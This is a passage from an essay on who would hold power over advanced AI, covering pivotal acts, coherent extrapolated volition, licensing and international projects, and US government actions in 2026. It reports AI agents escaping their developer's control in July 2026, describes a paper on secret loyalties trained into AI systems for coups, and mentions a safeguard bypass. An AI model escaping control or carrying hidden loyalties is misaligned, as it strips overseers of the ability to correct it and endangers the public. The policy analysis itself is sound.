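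Critch also thinks the usual argument for a pivotal act rests on the mistaken assumption that the company must do everything itself at the last minute. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches human-level AI, and it can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help to regulate the technology. He accepts that humanity should have ways to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to use them.

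One reader answered that people who favour a pivotal act have considered the United Nations and expect it to do nothing. The reader argued that saying humanity should act "is not a plan" if nobody can persuade humanity, and thought the real disagreement was over this pessimism. Another asked why the leading company would need to shut anyone down when its AI could develop vaccines, deter attackers and help rivals reach agreements, but conceded that a less cautious project might overtake a careful leader.

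The events of 2026 partly support each side. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July, the public and several chief executives took the danger much more seriously, as Critch had predicted, but the American government still declined to slow development. The failure to persuade the government does not make a pivotal act any better. Critch's complaint about fear and racing applies however badly persuasion is going, and a team that attacked its competitors could easily be wrong about whether its own AI was safe.

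### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky tried to describe how a team that gained decisive power over the future could avoid imposing its own values. He uses "volition" to mean what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were. The team's AI would estimate this for every living person, act on the wishes that agreed, and hold back where they conflicted.

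For example, most people might want to ban a harmless practice because they wrongly believe it spreads disease. An AI that obeyed a majority vote would enforce the ban, while one that followed extrapolated volition would act on what those people would want if they knew the truth, and would probably allow the practice.

Yudkowsky had political reasons for this design. He did not want a few programmers to decide humanity's fate, and he wanted to give people less reason to fight over who got to build the AI. A devout believer and an atheist might both accept the design, since each expects better-informed people to agree with him. One participant in the MIRI discussion concluded that, if such a system worked, it would not matter who switched it on.

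Much depends on "if such a system worked". Somebody has to write the procedure for extrapolating what people want, and different procedures could give different results. The designers would have to decide whether to count animals or people not yet born, and how much the extrapolation may change about a person before the result is no longer her opinion. People's extrapolated wishes might agree on little, in which case the AI would do little or its designers would have to loosen the rule. Another participant pointed out that the exercise was partly meant to discover things people do not yet know they want, so the result would probably include some that many living people oppose. Those people could not appeal, because the AI would already have taken into account what they would want if they were better informed.

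Yudkowsky discussed adding a final human judge who could review the predicted outcome and veto it, but someone would have to choose that judge too. He later treated the whole scheme as a goal for a well-understood system in the distant future, and thought the first powerful AI should do a limited job. MIRI later took a similar view and wanted the first team to end the immediate danger while otherwise influencing the future as little as possible.

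Coherent extrapolated volition addresses the fear that advocates would force their tastes on everyone. It does much less to prevent domination, since people would still live under a power they could not remove. Ngo also raised the practical problem that, until it was too late to object, outsiders could not tell whether a team had really built a system that follows coherent extrapolated volition or only claimed to.

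### Few developers or many

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers a different holder of decisive power, the state. It compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials.

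Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve serious global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would use the bomb. Bostrom imagines one extreme remedy in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers respond when software detects suspicious behaviour. He recognises that such a system could make tyranny worse and perhaps permanent, which is why the essay is so useful to Thiel in warning about world government.

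Most AI policy is far milder, but the preference for a few closely watched actors appears there too. The economist Robin Hanson, who has argued with this community for years, told Politico in 2023 that many effective altruists think AI would be safer with fewer players under close watch. Scott Alexander had considered one such rule in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It would let only three big companies research human-level AI, and make them do it slowly and carefully. He thought it would satisfy people who worry about alignment and "delight the three big tech companies". As a sort of libertarian, he hated the idea, but he would accept it if nothing else worked.

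His reason was that he feared a race. A single team with a clear lead could take its time over safety, but several close competitors could not. The unilateralist's curse gives this argument some support. If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 14 per cent with three developers and 40 per cent with ten.

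But a sole developer might abuse its position, with no competitors to prevent it. If such abuse would be as bad as an accident, one developer is safer than three only when the chance of abuse is below about 10 per cent. Against ten developers, the limit is about 37 per cent. These figures are invented and assume that accidents are independent, which real ones would not be, but they illustrate where the two sides disagree. People who mainly fear accidents will want fewer developers, while those who think a company or government with unrivalled AI would quite probably misuse it will want more, even if they believe everything the advocates say about the technology.

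Vitalik Buterin, one of the donors on Weiss-Blatt's map of the movement's funding, belongs to the second group. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he took the risk of extinction seriously but also feared handing advanced AI to a single organisation. He ran nine polls on Twitter that asked people whether they would rather let one group monopolise advanced AI or delay it for ten years. Delay won all nine, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. His followers are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that people who distrust monopoly do not necessarily want AI developed quickly.

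Buterin called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make attacks harder without putting anyone in charge, such as better air filters and vaccines against pandemics, secure software against hackers, and tools that let ordinary users flag false claims. The obvious weakness is that measures such as air filters would not stop a superintelligence. Buterin seems to have seen this too, because he added a way to pause in a January 2025 follow-up.

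The mechanism was designed with this question in mind. Large AI chips would run only if they received new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip in the world, so the three bodies could stop all the chips but could not single out a rival's. They would have a veto over industrial AI and almost no other power. The mechanism would still require every important chipmaker to take part, and a government might find a way to bypass the lock on its own chips.

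Another group of safety researchers studies concentration of power as a danger in its own right. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines how a few people could use AI to seize control of a country. Coups have always needed many helpers, and AI could replace them. The paper describes three ways this might happen. A leader could order the government's AI systems to be loyal to him personally. Someone could train a secret loyalty into these systems, which might pass it on to the next generation of AI they help build. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

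Heads of state are the obvious suspects in the first case, but AI executives are better placed to exploit the other two. The paper therefore treats leading AI companies, including those that safety advocates founded, as a threat. It proposes that companies forbid their models to help with coups, let outsiders inspect the models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent bodies so that no one person has sole access. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier.

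The paper weakens the criticism that the movement sees power as dangerous only in a machine, because it came from Forethought, which is very closely tied to effective altruism and where William MacAskill works. But by the time it appeared in 2025, advocates had already helped to start three leading AI companies and had spent years discussing plans that depended on one of those companies being ahead.

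### Six policies compared

The policies that advocates recommend put very different people in charge. Details vary between proposals, so the table describes a typical form of each policy.

| Policy | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Whether advocates gain authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A regulator or minister, before a company trains or releases a model | Courts, and the legislature that passed the law | Only if the government appoints them or relies on their tests |
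| A single international project | A governing board, probably chosen by a few powerful states | The member states, for as long as they can still control the project | A few might, as directors or senior scientists |
| A ban or pause | Governments that pass the law or sign the treaty, then the body that checks compliance | Legislatures, and any state strong enough to withdraw | Little, apart from advising on when to resume |
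| Outside audits | The auditor reports, and the company or a regulator decides what to do | Whoever hires or accredits the auditor | Some would, as auditors |
| Disclosure rules | The company, once it has published what the law requires | Regulators and courts, if it hides something | No, though they learn more, as everyone does |
| Liability | Judges and juries, after someone has suffered harm | Higher courts and the legislature | No, except as witnesses or parties to a case |

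Ngo argued in 2024 that most proposals for AI regulation would increase the advocates' power, because safety people would judge which models a company may release. Licensing is the policy he had most clearly in mind, and it could have that effect. Few people know how to test an advanced model for dangerous abilities, and many of them belong to the movement. A minister who cannot judge the tests herself may in practice have to accept their opinion. But she can also dismiss them, ignore them or pick somebody else.

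The regulator would also have a good deal of power over the companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. The government might start by requiring a reasonable safety test and later make demands about what the model may say about politics. Courts normally protect against this, but some licensing proposals would weaken that protection by exempting the regulator from parts of ordinary administrative procedure so that it could keep up with the technology. Licensing also suits companies that can afford it, as Andreessen warned.

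A single international project would concentrate the most power, because it would end the race to build advanced AI by leaving no rival that could stop it. Its supporters often compare it with CERN, the European physics laboratory, but CERN's particle accelerators can't be used to seize power. The states that founded an AI project could overrule its managers at first, but they might lose that ability if the project built a superintelligence that obeyed the managers.

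A ban differs from both because nobody gets the dangerous machine, so it comes closest to a pure veto over AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a public movement launched that autumn to demand an international agreement to slow AI down. Success would not give its organisers any office to hold. But someone would still have to inspect data centres and track chips around the world, and a pause would leave the companies that were ahead with the best models. Whoever could decide that it was safe to resume would also have a very valuable power, especially if they could resume first.

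Audits, disclosure and liability create much less authority, but they also do less to stop a determined developer. A company can publish an alarming test result and release the model the next day. Liability encourages care because careless companies expect to pay, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to sue in. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for near misses to make up for this, which would require juries to put a monetary value on disasters that never happened.

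Stronger versions of these policies begin to look like licensing. After the agent escapes of July 2026, a panelist from LawAI, a group of lawyers who work on AI policy, said that companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient. The panelist wanted compulsory reports, the power to investigate serious incidents, and a government able to respond to them. An agency would need the right to enter companies to investigate, and might need the right to switch off AI systems to respond.

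A policy strong enough to stop a reckless company also gives someone the power to stop a careful one, and advocates' good intentions do not remove this trade-off. When advocates argue for such a policy, they can also argue for courts, time limits and published rules to constrain it, and ask whether they would still want that power to exist if their opponents won the next election.

### Washington takes control of releases

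By 2026 the opponents of AI licensing had won. The Trump administration rejected licensing in principle but then acquired much of the power licensing would have given it.

The change began in April, when Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was extremely good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, pointed out that the order could not have created one, because it cited no statute that allowed a licensing requirement and courts would quickly have blocked the attempt.

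Ten days later, the administration turned to export controls, which normally restrict what companies sell abroad. The Commerce Department used them to bar every foreign national from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from other users, so it switched the models off for all its customers. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials had first asked the company to pause the release but failed to persuade it. They seem to have been alarmed by a report, apparently from Amazon, of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

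OpenAI had seen what happened to a company that refused the government, so it sought approval even though no law required it to. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The administration approved a wider launch in early July, by which time Anthropic's models were available again.

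The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, described the result in the same way. When Trump signed the order, the paper's author predicted that the voluntary programme would be compulsory in practice. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" that worked company by company without clear rules.

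The rules remained secret after the administration finished writing them in August. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not say in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. Conner, who also wrote the analysis for the Center for American Progress, worries that a president could use such a system to give the Republican Party, but not the Democrats, early access to a powerful model before an election, or to hold back a product that competes with one his family has invested in. There is no evidence that Trump has done either, but outsiders could not easily find out if he had.

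Many safety advocates, Anthropic included, had long wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, as Transformer noted with some amusement. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company maintained this position even on the day it lost its models, but wanted a process set out in law. The order had no published threshold or formal test, and it came from an administration that had been fighting the company since February over military uses of Claude. Transformer could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

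The advocates seem partly responsible for the order. They didn't write it, export controls existed long before them, and a president who wants to control an industry can usually find a statute to stretch. But Anthropic's own warning about Mythos gave the administration its reason, and years of argument that some models are too dangerous to release made the order easier to defend. The Center for American Progress, a critic of Trump, concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It wants Congress to pass a law that most advocates could support, letting presidents restrict a model temporarily if they disclose the restriction, courts can review it and Congress can overrule it.

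### The testing centre

If Ngo's prediction about safety people becoming judges were to come true anywhere in the American government, it would be at the small Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models. The Biden administration created the centre as the US AI Safety Institute, and Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety in 2024. At that time, critics could fairly say that a leading advocate had a say in how the government judged AI, although companies submitted their models voluntarily and the institute could not block any.

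Two years later, in April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the *Washington Post*'s report that he started on a Monday and the White House removed him that Thursday because officials disliked his connection with Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) gives a different account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, having been told that the department changed its mind while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Axios reported in July that his replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months.

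The centre has not had a permanent leader since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, adds that the centre has stopped publishing its findings about models and that the White House has asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Some people hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and attention. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

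One administration's behaviour doesn't show who will always hold such powers. A future president might bring Burns back, or put someone from Horizon's list of former fellows in charge. But the episode counts against the idea that safety advocates gain lasting control of an agency by helping to design it, because whoever wins the presidency decides who runs it.

### Auditors and the September accord

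The administration responded to the alarm of September 2026 by putting the companies in charge. On 29 September, Trump agreed on a one-page accord with six of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei called the accord only a start. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

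The accord had no deadlines until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has now promised to set up an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its safety controls by the end of January. An independent committee of its board should also aim to meet by the end of January to review its compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

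Outside audits are among safety advocates' most persistent requests, and some advocates will probably get the work. METR is an obvious candidate. The work would give the movement money, access and a reason for companies to listen to it, so Foundation for Freedom Online's complaint about evaluators who become overseers has some merit. But each company will choose its own auditor and can presumably choose another next time. It might not even need an auditor from the movement. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close earlier in the year to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models.

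The advocates also have little influence over the government body that deals with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines. His deputies there include Emil Michael, who had called the ideology behind the push for AI safety dystopian, and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. If an auditor concludes in January that a model is unsafe, the auditor can only report what it found. The company's leaders may then decide to hold the model back, or the Commerce Department may force them to, as it forced Anthropic in June.
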